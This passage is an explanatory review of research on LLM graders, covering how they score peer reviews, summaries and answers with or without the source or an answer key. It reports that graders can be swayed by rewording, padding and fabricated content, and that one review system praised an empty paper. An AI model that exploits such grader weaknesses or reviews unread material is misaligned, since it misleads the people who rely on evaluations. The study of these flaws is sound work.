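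The near-zero values for ICLR papers are therefore better evidence of a failing in the graders than the large positive values for medical answers. There is good reason to believe that the surface reports for ICLR papers were worse, yet the graders did not mark them down. The medical answers that received a large bonus may have deserved it.

Another doubt is that Haiku graded reports it had written itself. On all four datasets where the average scores rose, Haiku gave the surface reports the biggest gain, followed by Sonnet, from the same company, and then GPT-5-mini. A preference for one's own style would produce that order, though many of the intervals overlap. GPT-5-mini still gave the medical answers a gain of 1.01, so such a preference can explain only a small part of the medical result.

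### How graders can agree with people and still be easy to manipulate

These graders did well on the usual measure, agreement with human ratings. On the student proposals, the rank correlation between their scores and the instructor's grades was 0.57 for Haiku, 0.62 for Sonnet and 0.63 for GPT-5-mini. On a second set of student peer reviews it ranged from 0.46 to 0.54, and on news summaries from 0.40 to 0.48. On all three, the best grader beat every other metric in the study. Agreement was weakest on the health questions, at 0.26 to 0.32. That may be partly because clinicians found most of those answers acceptable, which left little variation in the ratings for a grader to match.

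The same graders failed most of the 30 manipulation tests. Scores rose significantly in 18 tests for Sonnet, 19 for GPT-5-mini, 20 for Haiku and 26 for GPT-4o-mini.

These results don't conflict, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the texts. Suppose a grader gives five reviews 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, in the same order as the instructor. If all five students have a chatbot rewrite their reviews and each gains a point, the order stays the same and the correlation stays perfect. But if only the student with a 5 does this and gains a point and a half, that student overtakes the one with a 6 without adding any observations. A correlation calculated on the original reviews doesn't reveal this, because nobody in that sample was trying to exploit the grader.

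Ordinary samples also don't show what the grader is responding to, because careful students' reviews tend to look thorough. The manipulation tests change only how the answers look. On the forum and exam questions, the researchers had a model write one version of each answer with hedged claims and another with exaggerated ones. In the hedged version, a statement like "the method is effective" became "the method may have some merit". Hedging raised Sonnet's scores by 0.30 and GPT-5-mini's by 0.39, while exaggeration raised them by 0.18 and 0.24. Opposite changes in confidence can hardly both have made the same answers more accurate. A language model had rewritten the text in both versions, which seems the most likely cause of the gains.

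The count of failures makes the graders look somewhat worse than they are, because a small increase counts as much as a large one. One of GPT-5-mini's failures was a rise of 0.09 after rephrasing, enough for a random rewritten review to outscore a random original about 53 times in 100 instead of 50. GPT-4o-mini raised its scores for the student reviews by 1.74 when the researchers made them more positive, enough for the rewritten review to score higher about 89 times in 100.

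How much this matters depends on who knows about the grader. A teacher who uses it once to grade old reviews can rely on the correlation to some extent. The manipulation tests are the better guide if students know a model will grade them, or if a developer trains another model on the scores, because even a small gain is worth pursuing when it takes no effort.

### Models released since

No published surface-report test seems to cover models released in the second half of 2026. All four graders in the August study date from 2025 or earlier, so its results may understate what the best current graders can do.

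Recent studies of newer graders address other questions. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) examines whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 notice that a cited clause is out of date. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares the accuracy of graders that include Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In its base setting, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 96.8% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 94.8%, a difference of five errors. Haiku was that accurate in an ordinary test, yet it failed to mark down reviews by a writer who had never seen the paper under review. Sonnet 5's high score is therefore weak evidence of how it would grade such reviews.

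Better models could change the result in either direction. A stronger grader should be better at noticing that a review never goes beyond the abstract, but a stronger model writing the review can also infer more from that abstract, including which experiments the authors probably ran, and will make fewer mistakes that reveal it hasn't read the paper. If the grader has only a second review for comparison, it may be unable to tell a good inference from something the reviewer read.

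## Graders with and without the source or an answer key

A grader can't check whether a peer reviewer's criticism of a paper is true if it has only another review to compare it with. Giving the grader the paper makes this check possible, just as a news article lets it check a summary and an answer key lets it check an answer. In several experiments, the same grader judged the same texts with and without this material. Having the material helped a great deal with translations, most summaries and factual answers, but much less with peer reviews.

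### Ten tasks with one writer

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, compared graders on ten tasks: two kinds of German-to-English translation, seven kinds of summary, and reviews of 100 papers from ICLR 2023. For each task they wrote about 30 instructions, and GPT-4o-mini followed each one on the same sources. The instructions fell into four groups:

- **Faithful:** do the task accurately. For peer review, this group also included the real ICLR reviews.
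- **Restyled:** keep the content but change the presentation, for instance by translating a sentence as poetry.
- **Strategic:** distort the source, for instance by changing numbers or outcomes.
- **Low-effort:** do as little as possible, for instance by summarising only the headline and first paragraph, or by taking notes that would suit any machine-learning paper.

This design avoids the main flaw of the abstract-only experiment, in which the writer changed along with the information. Here GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly everything and put every review into the same template, so a preference for model-written prose can't explain much of the difference between the groups. However, the low-effort writer had the whole source and was only imitating someone who knew little, so its text may contain some information from the source.

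GPT-4o-mini was also the grader. It compared two texts at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie, and a text's score was the share of comparisons it won. The grader did this once with the source in its prompt and once without. (The study labels these conditions "ref" and "no ref", but the extra material was the source, not an answer key.)

Robertson and Koyejo then compared the good-faith texts (faithful and restyled) with the problematic ones (strategic and low-effort), whose writers were told to distort or skimp. Their d has the opposite sign from the one used so far, so a positive value means that the grader correctly scored the good-faith texts higher.

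| Task | d without the source | d with the source |
|---|---|---|
| News translation | +0.24 | +2.53 |
| Literary translation | −0.62 | +3.50 |
| Summaries of chats (SamSum) | +0.54 | +2.70 |
| Summaries of medical papers (PubMed) | +3.25 | +8.14 |
| Summaries of several news stories (Multi-News) | +0.54 | +4.06 |
| Summaries of US bills (BillSum) | +0.16 | +4.23 |
| Summaries of news stories (CNN/Daily Mail) | +0.72 | +3.55 |
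| Summaries of Reddit stories (Reddit TIFU) | +0.05 | +2.70 |
| Very short news summaries (XSum) | −0.28 | +3.39 |
| Reviews of ICLR papers | −1.69 | +0.26 |

The researchers had preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their hypotheses publicly in advance, and had defined success as a d above 0.5. According to the results table, the grader succeeded in four of ten tasks without the source and nine of ten with it. Two of the four successes without the source were narrow, with a d of 0.54. The body of the paper reports six successes without the source, which doesn't match the table.

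These d values, some as high as 8, are not comparable to the +0.715 for abstract-only reviews. Each one compares averages over many texts on the same source, and averages vary much less than single texts do. In a second analysis, Robertson and Koyejo checked how often the grader's scores ranked a pair of faithful texts above a pair with one faithful and one problematic text. When the grader had the source, the AUC was between 0.65 and 0.74 for translations and summaries, but 0.48 for ICLR reviews, which is no better than guessing.

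### Fabricated texts that outscored human ones

The study's appendix reports how often some of the texts won their comparisons. All four kinds of fabricated text beat the human originals, whether or not the grader had the source.

| Text | Won without the source | Won with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Human news summary | 12% | 23% |
| Faithful news summary | 83% | 88% |
| News summary with altered facts | 67% | 32% |
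| News summary with hints of a conspiracy | 78% | 70% |
| Real ICLR review | 38% | 44% |
| Faithful review | 91% | 70% |
| Review with altered results | 75% | 57% |
| Review that misdescribes the method | 91% | 62% |
| Low-effort review | 78% | 54% |

For the conspiracy summaries, the writer had to add subtle hints of hidden agendas that were not in the article. For the reviews that misdescribe the method, it had to attribute a significantly different method to the paper while keeping the paper's terminology and claimed results. When the grader did not have the paper, it rated these reviews as highly as the faithful ones.

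The human-written news summaries probably lost because they were short, averaging 43 words against 106 for the faithful model-written ones. It is fairer to compare each fabricated text with the faithful text by the same model. In that comparison, the faithful summaries led those with altered facts by 16 percentage points when graders didn't have the article and by about 55 when they did. Their lead over the conspiracy summaries grew much less, from about 5 points to 17. A likely reason is that a changed number contradicts the article, but a hint of a hidden agenda doesn't conflict with any particular statement in it.

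Giving the grader the paper helped much less with reviews. The faithful reviews' lead over those with altered results shrank slightly, from 16 points to 13, while their lead over the low-effort reviews rose from 13 points to 16. The grader also began to prefer the faithful reviews to those that misdescribed the method, by 8 points. A grader that compared each reported result with the paper should have done far better.

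The value of −1.69 for ICLR reviews still makes the failure look worse than it was. The grader without the paper preferred the faithful reviews to the low-effort ones and to those with altered results. The other reviews in the good-faith group lowered its average, and 12 of the group's 16 instructions were restylings. One was to make constant unfair comparisons with other work, another was to obsess over notation, and another was to gloss over the paper's limitations. A sensible editor might also rank such reviews below a calm low-effort one. Robertson and Koyejo had planned to analyse the four groups separately but merged them into two during the analysis.

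In literary translation, giving the grader the German source reversed the result, from −0.62 to +3.50. Without the source, the grader couldn't know that a smooth English sentence had a different meaning. The same objection could apply here, because a translation in the style of the year 2200 counts as good faith and one in simple words counts as low effort, but the reversal shows that the categories can't be the whole explanation.

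### The replication with a stronger grader

Robertson and Koyejo repeated part of the study with Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta. d rose from +0.41 without the source to +4.74 with it on 30 literary translations, and from +4.81 to +9.68 on 100 summaries of medical papers.

With the source, the Llama grader also did better than the study's own method, which asks a model whether two texts come from the same source. That method scored 1.85 and 6.71 on the same tasks. This weakens the study's general conclusion that measuring shared information works better than asking for a judgement of quality, but does not overturn it. The replication covered only the two tasks on which the GPT-4o-mini grader had already beaten the method, and not the eight on which the method was ahead. It also left out peer review, where a stronger grader would have been most informative.

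### Newer graders and the choice of material

More recently, Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Without the document, the graders' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587, not far above chance. With it, they reached 0.775 to 0.795. Using a more expensive model did not make up for the missing document, even though Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

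In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not allow an estimate. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked this reply three times without the passages and flagged no problems, because admitting ignorance is usually a good sign. When given the passages, it identified a price range per square foot in the first one. A writer who hasn't read the material can sound careful in the same way.

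For news summaries, giving the grader the original article mainly reduced false alarms. Without the article, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With it, the grader flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and caught slightly fewer errors. A grader without the source can therefore be too suspicious as well as too trusting, and in both cases its verdicts do little to distinguish true statements from false ones.

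Giving a grader more material doesn't always make it more accurate. When Kumar and colleagues added a human-written reference summary alongside the article, balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.618, because the grader began objecting to correct sentences whose content wasn't in the reference. A second review of the same paper may mislead a grader in the same way, since it is also only one of many acceptable reviews. Wrong passages were worse than none: the grader raised 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer with the right passages, 12.4 with no passages, and 20.9 when the researchers substituted passages for another question.

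### Factual answers and answer keys

A reference is much more useful when a question has only one correct answer. On 500 pairs of correct and invented answers, Kumar and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.645 when the grader had only the question and the answer, 0.852 when it also had the relevant background text, and 0.919 when it had the answer key instead. The key helps partly because the correct answers repeat it. The share of invented answers that the grader caught rose less, from 85% with the background text to 88% with the key.

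How much a grader needs an answer key depends on whether it could have answered the question itself. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark. Six language models produced 1,200 answers. Three people marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear verdict. Five of the models then graded the rest as correct or incorrect.

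The researchers measured agreement with the human verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its kappa as a grader was 0.46 without an answer key and 0.59 with a human-written one. On questions it had got wrong, its kappa was 0.16 without a key and 0.81 with one. The other four graders followed the same pattern, with kappas on the questions they had got wrong ranging from 0.03 to 0.18 without a key and from 0.56 to 0.69 with one. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small grader, agreed with the experts more when it had a key than GPT-4o did without one.

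So a grader that doesn't know the answer can judge little beyond whether the text sounds right. These graders are old, and a current model would get more of the questions right, so an answer key should help it less on average. The key would probably still help on questions that are hard for that model.

Graders without a reference or answer key tend to err in the writer's favour. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested graders in three languages and found that they tended to accept incorrect answers when they had no key. Adding the key reversed up to 85% of the verdicts, depending on the setting. On a subset that people had also graded, the reversals generally brought the graders closer to the human verdicts. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar leniency in numerical ratings. When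 12 graders rated answers to 5,000 prompts without a reference, their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, because most answers look good when read alone.

### When the key is wrong

Answer keys can contain many mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 keys GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions either gave a wrong answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning. They corrected those keys before running their experiment.

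They also tested bad keys directly, by having people edit correct keys so that the final answer was wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five graders' average kappa was 0.21 with these keys, compared with 0.46 without a key and 0.69 with a correct human-written one. A key from an unrelated question did little harm, with a kappa of 0.50. A slightly wrong key is worse than none because the grader follows it and rejects correct answers. Occasionally a grader detected the mistake and did not follow the key.

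In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this overruling on a larger scale, with 13 graders and four sets of factual questions. They replaced each correct key with a wrong one and had the graders mark two answers, one that matched the new key and one that matched the old. A verdict counted as accurate if it followed whichever key the grader had been given. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new key was a random term of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was a plausible wrong answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 points on every set. Graders typically erred by rejecting an answer that matched the new key.

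Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on science questions with random keys from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2, apparently because this gave it more opportunity to recall its own answers.

Lee and colleagues count every such departure from the key as a failure, which makes sense for someone who needs the grader to follow instructions. For someone who wants true answers to score well, GPT-4o's tendency to depart from the key is partly useful, because the keys were wrong. It becomes a problem when the key is right and the grader's knowledge is mistaken or out of date. The results are somewhat reassuring about outdated knowledge, because graders departed from the new key less on questions about fast-changing facts.

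More worryingly, when a wrong key matched the grader's own mistaken belief, graders followed it almost as reliably as a correct key. A grader therefore can't be relied on to catch a mistake in the key that it would make itself, and a key written by the same model is especially likely to contain one. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its kappa for choosing the correct one of two answers fell from 0.30 to 0.16 when Krumdick and colleagues let it use its own answers as the key. With such a key, a grader would give full marks to a fabricated answer that repeats its mistake and fail an informed one. People can remedy this without writing keys from scratch. Keys that GPT-4o had written and people had checked gave a kappa of 0.61, not much below the 0.69 for human-written keys.

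### What access to the source leaves unrepaired

Giving a grader the source largely solves the first problem described at the start, that the grader lacks the information needed to check a text. It helps less with the second, that the grader fails to use that information, especially when the source is long. Kumar and colleagues found that for long documents, access to the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Research papers are long, which may be one reason GPT-4o-mini made so little use of the ICLR papers.

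Giving the grader only the relevant passages might help. In a test on shorter sources, Kumar and colleagues gave the grader only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% with the whole source, and raised slightly more false complaints. Requiring the grader to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

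But these methods look for claims that conflict with the source or lack support in it, and an uninformed writer can avoid making such claims. "The evaluation should cover more datasets" is consistent with almost every paper, so a grader could check it against the full text and find no error. Fabricated results are easier to catch with the source because the grader can look them up. To catch a review that says little, the grader has to check whether the review's comments depend on anything beyond the abstract. The 2024 experiment with GPT-4o suggests that having the paper in the prompt isn't enough to make a grader do this.

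## The same review in better prose

In one of the manipulation tests it failed in 2024, GPT-4o gave reviews slightly higher scores after they were rephrased, even though their points stayed the same. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) extends the test to 29 measures of review quality and two newer graders.

Reviewers now often make this kind of change. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 35.5% of the reviews at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference that had banned LLM use. The detector almost never flags purely human text, but it catches only 39.5% of human reviews that an LLM has polished without changing their points, so the true share of reviews with some LLM help is probably higher.

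### How the researchers made and checked the rewrites

The rewrites came from an existing dataset. In *PeerPrism*, Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) collected 674 human reviews of 160 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, from 2021 to 2024. They had six models rewrite each review, for a total of 4,044 rewrites. The models saw only the review, not the paper, and were told to change the style without adding information.

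For the rewriting study, three graduate students in computer science compared 50 rewrites with their originals, two students to a pair. Their average ratings for faithfulness were 4.28, 4.96 and 4.28 out of 5. In 94% of their judgements, they found that the two versions would give an author essentially the same feedback. A few rewrites may therefore have lost or altered something, but probably not enough to explain large changes in score.

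The 29 measures came from four earlier projects:

- **ReviewEval** counts the insights in a review and rates its depth.
- **REMOR** scores components such as criticism, praise and suggestions.
- **RottenReviews** uses broad ratings such as comprehensiveness and fairness.
- **ScholarPeer** scores a review by comparing it with human reviewing.

The researchers left out three of these projects' measures that were meant to capture style or presentation. GPT-5-mini then graded the originals and the rewrites with each project's own prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the grading as a check.

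### Is there a shift, and is it small enough to ignore?

The researchers subtracted each original's score from the rewrite's score and ran two tests on the differences.

The first, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, checks whether there is any shift. If rewriting had no systematic effect, rises and falls would roughly balance. The test ranks the changes by size and calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce such a lopsided result. With enough pairs, it can detect even a trivial shift.

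The second, an equivalence test, checks whether the shift is small enough to ignore. The researchers set a margin on either side of zero, equal to 0.2 times the standard deviation of the changes. A measure met their robustness criterion if the data gave strong evidence that its average change lay inside this margin. This is a stronger result than failing to find a shift.

Of the 29 measures, 23 shifted significantly and seven were robust. The only measure with both results was RottenReviews' rating of how relevant a review is to its paper. It rose by 0.012 on a five-point scale, which was statistically significant but well inside the 0.026 margin for robustness.

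The margin widens as a measure gets noisier. ReviewEval's count of insights typically changed by about five between two versions of the same review, so a shift of one insight in its average would still count as negligible. A measure that assigned scores at random would easily pass both tests. Robustness in this sense means only that rewriting gives no advantage on average, and the score of any one review may still be unreliable.

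### Which measures moved

The table shows ten of the measures. The fourth column gives the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so values between −0.2 and +0.2 are inside the margin. These values can't be compared with the d used for earlier experiments, which divides by the spread of the scores themselves.

| Measure | Scale | Average change | Change ÷ its SD |
|---|---|---|---|
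| Number of insights (ReviewEval) | count | −0.356 | −0.07 |
| Actionability score (ReviewEval) | 0–1 | +0.001 | +0.01 |
| Criticism (REMOR) | 0–1 | +0.017 | +0.09 |
| Relevance (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.012 | +0.09 |
| Overall depth (ReviewEval) | 0–1 | +0.058 | +0.28 |
| Constructiveness (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.311 | +0.59 |
| Comprehensiveness (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.383 | +0.93 |
| Overall score (RottenReviews) | 0–100 | +5.573 | +1.08 |
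| Constructive value (ScholarPeer) | 1–10 | −0.707 | −0.79 |
| Analytical depth (ScholarPeer) | 1–10 | −1.192 | −1.52 |

Only the first four are robust. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 82% of the rewrites scored higher than their originals on comprehensiveness, and about 94% scored lower on ScholarPeer's analytical depth.

The steady measures mostly concern things a grader can locate in the text, such as a criticism or a comment on the methods. The broad ratings depend on the grader's overall impression, which tone and organisation can easily affect. REMOR's scores for praise and for suggestions are exceptions, because they are just as concrete but rose slightly. Arabzadeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Evaluation of AI Assisted Peer Review*, draw the same contrast from their work at Reviewerly, a company that sells tools for checking reviews. They add that concrete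 measures aren't enough, because a good reviewer also has to decide which problems matter most. A count of criticisms would favour a review with six complaints about formatting over one that identifies one fatal error in a proof.

The evidence that the concrete measures are steady is also weaker than the headline suggests. The researchers report that Gemini put 24 of the 29 measures in the same category as GPT-5-mini did, but their results table shows 23. Four of the six measures the graders disagreed on, including criticism and relevance, were robust with GPT-5-mini. Only the three ReviewEval measures based on counting insights were robust with both graders.

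The totals of 23 and seven also depend on the sample size. Judging from the published p-values, only the ScholarPeer measures used all 4,044 pairs, and the other 24 measures used about 1,000. With all the pairs, two more ReviewEval measures would probably have qualified as robust. The large shifts in the broad ratings would remain under any reasonable choice of sample or margin.

### Why the comparison scores fell

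ScholarPeer's scores fell while most of the others rose, and its scoring method may explain why. The score in *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) is meant to show whether an AI reviewer adds anything to human reviewing. The grader uses the strongest points that any human reviewer made about the paper as the baseline. A score of 5 means the new review is about as good as those points, 10 means it is transformative, and 1 means it misses critical points.

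In the rewriting study, the grader compared each review with a "paired human-written reference". The researchers suggest that rewriting made a review look less like its reference, and that the grader treated the difference as a loss of quality. They don't make clear whether the reference was the original review itself. If it was, their explanation would be especially likely, because the grader would have compared the original with an exact copy of itself, and a rewrite could hardly have scored higher.

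Some of the fall could also be deserved, because a grader that has a human review to compare against can notice details that the rewrite dropped. But the students judged nearly all the rewrites they checked to be equivalent, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of more than a point in analytical depth. Wording still seems to affect the grader's scores when it has a human review for comparison, but in a different way.

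### Could the rewrites really be better?

A clearer review can be more useful even if it makes the same points, because an author can't act on a comment they don't understand. If the rewrites were clearer, a higher score for constructiveness would be partly correct, so it would be unfair to count it as an error.

However, the reviews don't seem to have really improved. After the same kind of rewriting, the same grader's scores rose for RottenReviews' constructiveness but fell for ScholarPeer's constructive value. Both should have risen if the reviews had become more constructive. The results for actionability were also inconsistent. RottenReviews' broad rating rose by 0.291 out of 5, while ReviewEval's count of actionable insights fell slightly and its actionability score stayed the same. The rewrites apparently made the reviews look better to the grader without giving authors more to act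 on.

The rewrites may not have been easier to read. Sadeghian and colleagues measured them with the Flesch formula, which gives higher scores to texts with shorter words and sentences. The human reviews averaged 37.8 and the rewrites 17.3, a score that indicates very difficult prose. The rewrites also contained fewer questions (1.5 per review instead of 2.3) and fewer words such as "I" and "we" (1.9 instead of 5.0). The formula doesn't measure organisation, so a rewrite with long words could still be easier to follow. But the grader may well have been rewarding formality more than clarity.

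The most direct test would be to give some authors the original reviews and others the rewrites, then compare how well they understood the criticisms and what they changed in their papers. The rewriting study didn't do this, so its strongest evidence of a fault is the rise in the ratings that clarity should affect least. On five-point scales, objectivity rose by 0.372 and fairness by 0.310, although the reviewers' judgements of the papers hadn't changed.

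### People also reward padding

Human readers make a similar mistake with length. For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at NeurIPS 2022. They took one review of each of ten papers and lengthened it by hand, from an average of 268 words to 755, without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as sentences, and copied in the paper's abstract.

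Each of 458 experienced reviewers and meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviews of a paper) then rated either the short or the long version of one review. They had access to the paper but had not reviewed it. The short versions averaged 3.73 out of 7 and the long ones 4.29. In a random pair of ratings, one for each version of the same review, the long version was rated higher 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. If ratings follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a d of about +0.5.

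The evaluators also rated the reviews on understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness, the same four criteria that Xu and colleagues later gave GPT-4o. The coverage score rose the most, by 0.83 on a five-point scale, and the understanding score rose the least, by 0.25. A longer review presumably seems to cover more, even when the added text repeats points already made.

This experiment changed length, while the rewriting study changed style, so comparing them doesn't show whether people or LLM graders are more easily swayed. The evaluators also knew that their ratings had no consequences and may have read quickly. Still, the result weakens a common defence of LLM graders, which is that they agree with human ratings. If people also give extra credit for padding, a grader can agree with them partly because it has the same bias.

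### Agreement among graders

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that AI graders from different companies can agree because they respond to the same surface cues, such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone. That would make agreement among graders a weaker alternative when human ratings are unreliable. They had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score texts that 32 models had written for 100 writing tasks, at 11 settings of the graders' randomness, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

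The graders ranked the 32 models almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual texts had an average correlation of only 0.72. Averaging over 100 texts cancels many errors, and the models ranged from incoherent to strong, so almost any competent grader would get the ranking roughly right. An editor judging a single review needs the score for an individual text, which is much less certain.

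Graders can agree and still be wrong. In one example, a model wrote a pitch to investors for a tutoring company in China, with confident forecasts of revenue from schoolchildren. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. Neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. Song and colleagues then had the graders write down background knowledge about the subject and their possible biases before drawing up criteria and scoring the pitch. Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and pointed out the ban, and GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7. Gemini stayed at 9.9 and praised the pitch for turning policy constraints into an advantage.

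This procedure reduced agreement across all tasks. For texts by DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the 32 models, the average correlation between graders fell from 0.643 to 0.426. Song and colleagues conclude that the earlier agreement was largely superficial. But besides recalling more knowledge, each grader also wrote its own criteria, so the graders were no longer judging the same qualities. In a further comparison, graders with separate criteria had a correlation of about 0.24, and just giving them the same five headings, such as content and style, raised it to about 0.62. Much of the drop in agreement could therefore come from the separate criteria.

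The study also had no human ratings or other standard of correctness, so it can't show that the graders became more accurate as they agreed less. The tutoring pitch is good evidence that graders can agree and still be wrong, but it is one hand-picked case and doesn't show how often this happens. In the rewriting study's check with Gemini, both graders gave higher ratings for comprehensiveness after a rewrite. Their agreement shows that the effect isn't peculiar to one model, but the tutoring case suggests that it doesn't show the rewrites are more comprehensive.

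### A score for reasoning instead of polish

Another possible remedy is to have the grader look for signs of reasoning. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called Kahneman4Review. The name refers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 3,563 reviews on nine qualities, such as whether each criticism cites specific evidence and whether an author could refute it, and gave each review an overall reasoning-quality score from 1 to 5. The grader saw the review, the conference name and the reviewer's rating of the paper, but not the paper itself.

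The score had no detectable link to whether a paper was accepted as a talk, a shorter "spotlight" or a poster (p = 0.26). This is weak evidence about the score, because all three tiers consist of accepted papers and a careful reviewer can write an excellent review of a weak paper. In a more relevant test, the researchers compared the scores of 37 reviewers whom the conference's area chairs had criticised in writing with those of 109 other reviewers of the same papers. The difference was negligible (d = −0.03), although a sample of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more.

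The score seems to be affected by a review's form. The 101 reviews from a public showcase of an AI reviewer averaged 3.50, compared with 2.86 for human reviews from 2025. The AI reviews were longer, and Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that length and venue explain 74% of the gap. That figure is doubtful because the AI reviews form a "venue" of their own, so the regression as described can't separate the effect of AI authorship from that of venue. The AI reviews also covered different papers from the human ones and may have been selected for quality. A single factor explained 65% of the variation in the nine qualities, so they were hardly distinct. The grader apparently scored all nine by how analytical a review looked overall.

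Length alone didn't guarantee a good score. Two human reviewers each submitted 40 numbered weaknesses and 40 matching questions, such as a request to report standard deviations. The grader labelled both reviews intuitive rather than analytical and flagged them as inflated checklists. A grader can evidently recognise some kinds of padding when its instructions describe them.

The average score of ICLR reviews also fell, from 3.03 in 2021 and 2022 to 2.91 in 2023 and 2.80 in 2025. *Twice-Told Critiques* notes that the ICLR 2023 reviews were due before ChatGPT's release. The first drop therefore didn't coincide with the spread of LLMs, although Chen, Wang and colleagues say it did. They don't claim that LLMs caused it.

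The study also includes a small pilot that reverses the rewriting test by keeping the form fixed and changing the substance. For each of 35 ICLR papers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified one serious concern that an author could in principle refute. It then wrote two reviews, each about 250 words, with similar amounts of specific-looking detail. One made the serious concern its main criticism, and the other made only peripheral requests. The review with the serious concern received the higher reasoning score in 33 of the 35 pairs.

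This is encouraging because it suggests that a grader can tell a central criticism from a trivial one when both are equally polished. However, the same family of models wrote and rated the reviews, so the scores may reflect what those models treat as a serious concern. Nobody checked whether the concerns were correct, and the grader never saw the papers, so a reviewer who invented an equally serious flaw would presumably have scored just as well.

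## Papers with missing text, invented results and invented product reviews

A grader that scores a peer review can check it against the paper, if someone supplies the paper. An LLM that reviews the paper itself rarely has anything comparable to check against. It usually has only a description of the experiments, just as a grader of a product review usually has only a description of someone's time with the product. From the text alone, a reader can notice a missing section or two results that contradict each other, but it is much harder to judge whether the experiments took place.

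### Papers with most of their text missing

In *Are We There Yet?* (December 2024), Ye, Pang and colleagues gave incomplete papers to three automated review systems, all running on GPT-4o, starting with an empty file. LLM Review wrote a fluent review that praised the paper's "novel methodology" and called it well written. The other two, AgentReview and the reviewing part of AI Scientist, detected that the file was empty.

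The researchers then added text in steps and compared the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Text in the file | LLM Review | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

Removing a paper's methods, experiments and conclusions lowered its score by an average of 0.05 to 0.23 points, though a human reviewer would presumably have sent such a paper back. If the margins published with these averages are standard deviations, the effect size (d) was about −0.4 for LLM Review, −0.15 for AgentReview and −0.06 for AI Scientist.

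The systems penalised title-only papers, with d between −0.7 and −2.0 by the same calculation. Ye and colleagues also consider this drop insignificant because the ranges of the ratings overlap, but two sets of ratings can overlap a good deal and still have clearly different averages. It is more surprising that AgentReview gave these papers an average rating of 4.83.

Three open-weight models showed the same pattern as GPT-4o. Each gave the partial papers more than 95% of the rating it gave the whole papers, and Llama 3.1 70B rated the partial papers slightly higher. These percentages make the problem look a little worse than it is, because the systems gave most papers similar ratings. With LLM Review, the partial papers received 96% of the whole-paper rating, but the 4% difference was over a third of the usual spread between papers. A second model, trained on real reviews, estimated LLM Review's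 ratings from the text and may have missed some of the difference.

The ratings of the partial papers may still have been roughly right, since the full text usually makes LLM ratings only slightly more accurate. But a reviewer also has to judge whether the evidence supports the claims, and these papers contained almost no evidence.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the more recent evidence also comes from older models. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large review 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, with and without the figures. The review form had a field for comments on figures, where the models were told to write "not assessable" if the figures were missing. Half of the reviews written without figures described them anyway, though some of these descriptions may have come from the captions or the paper's own account of its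 figures.

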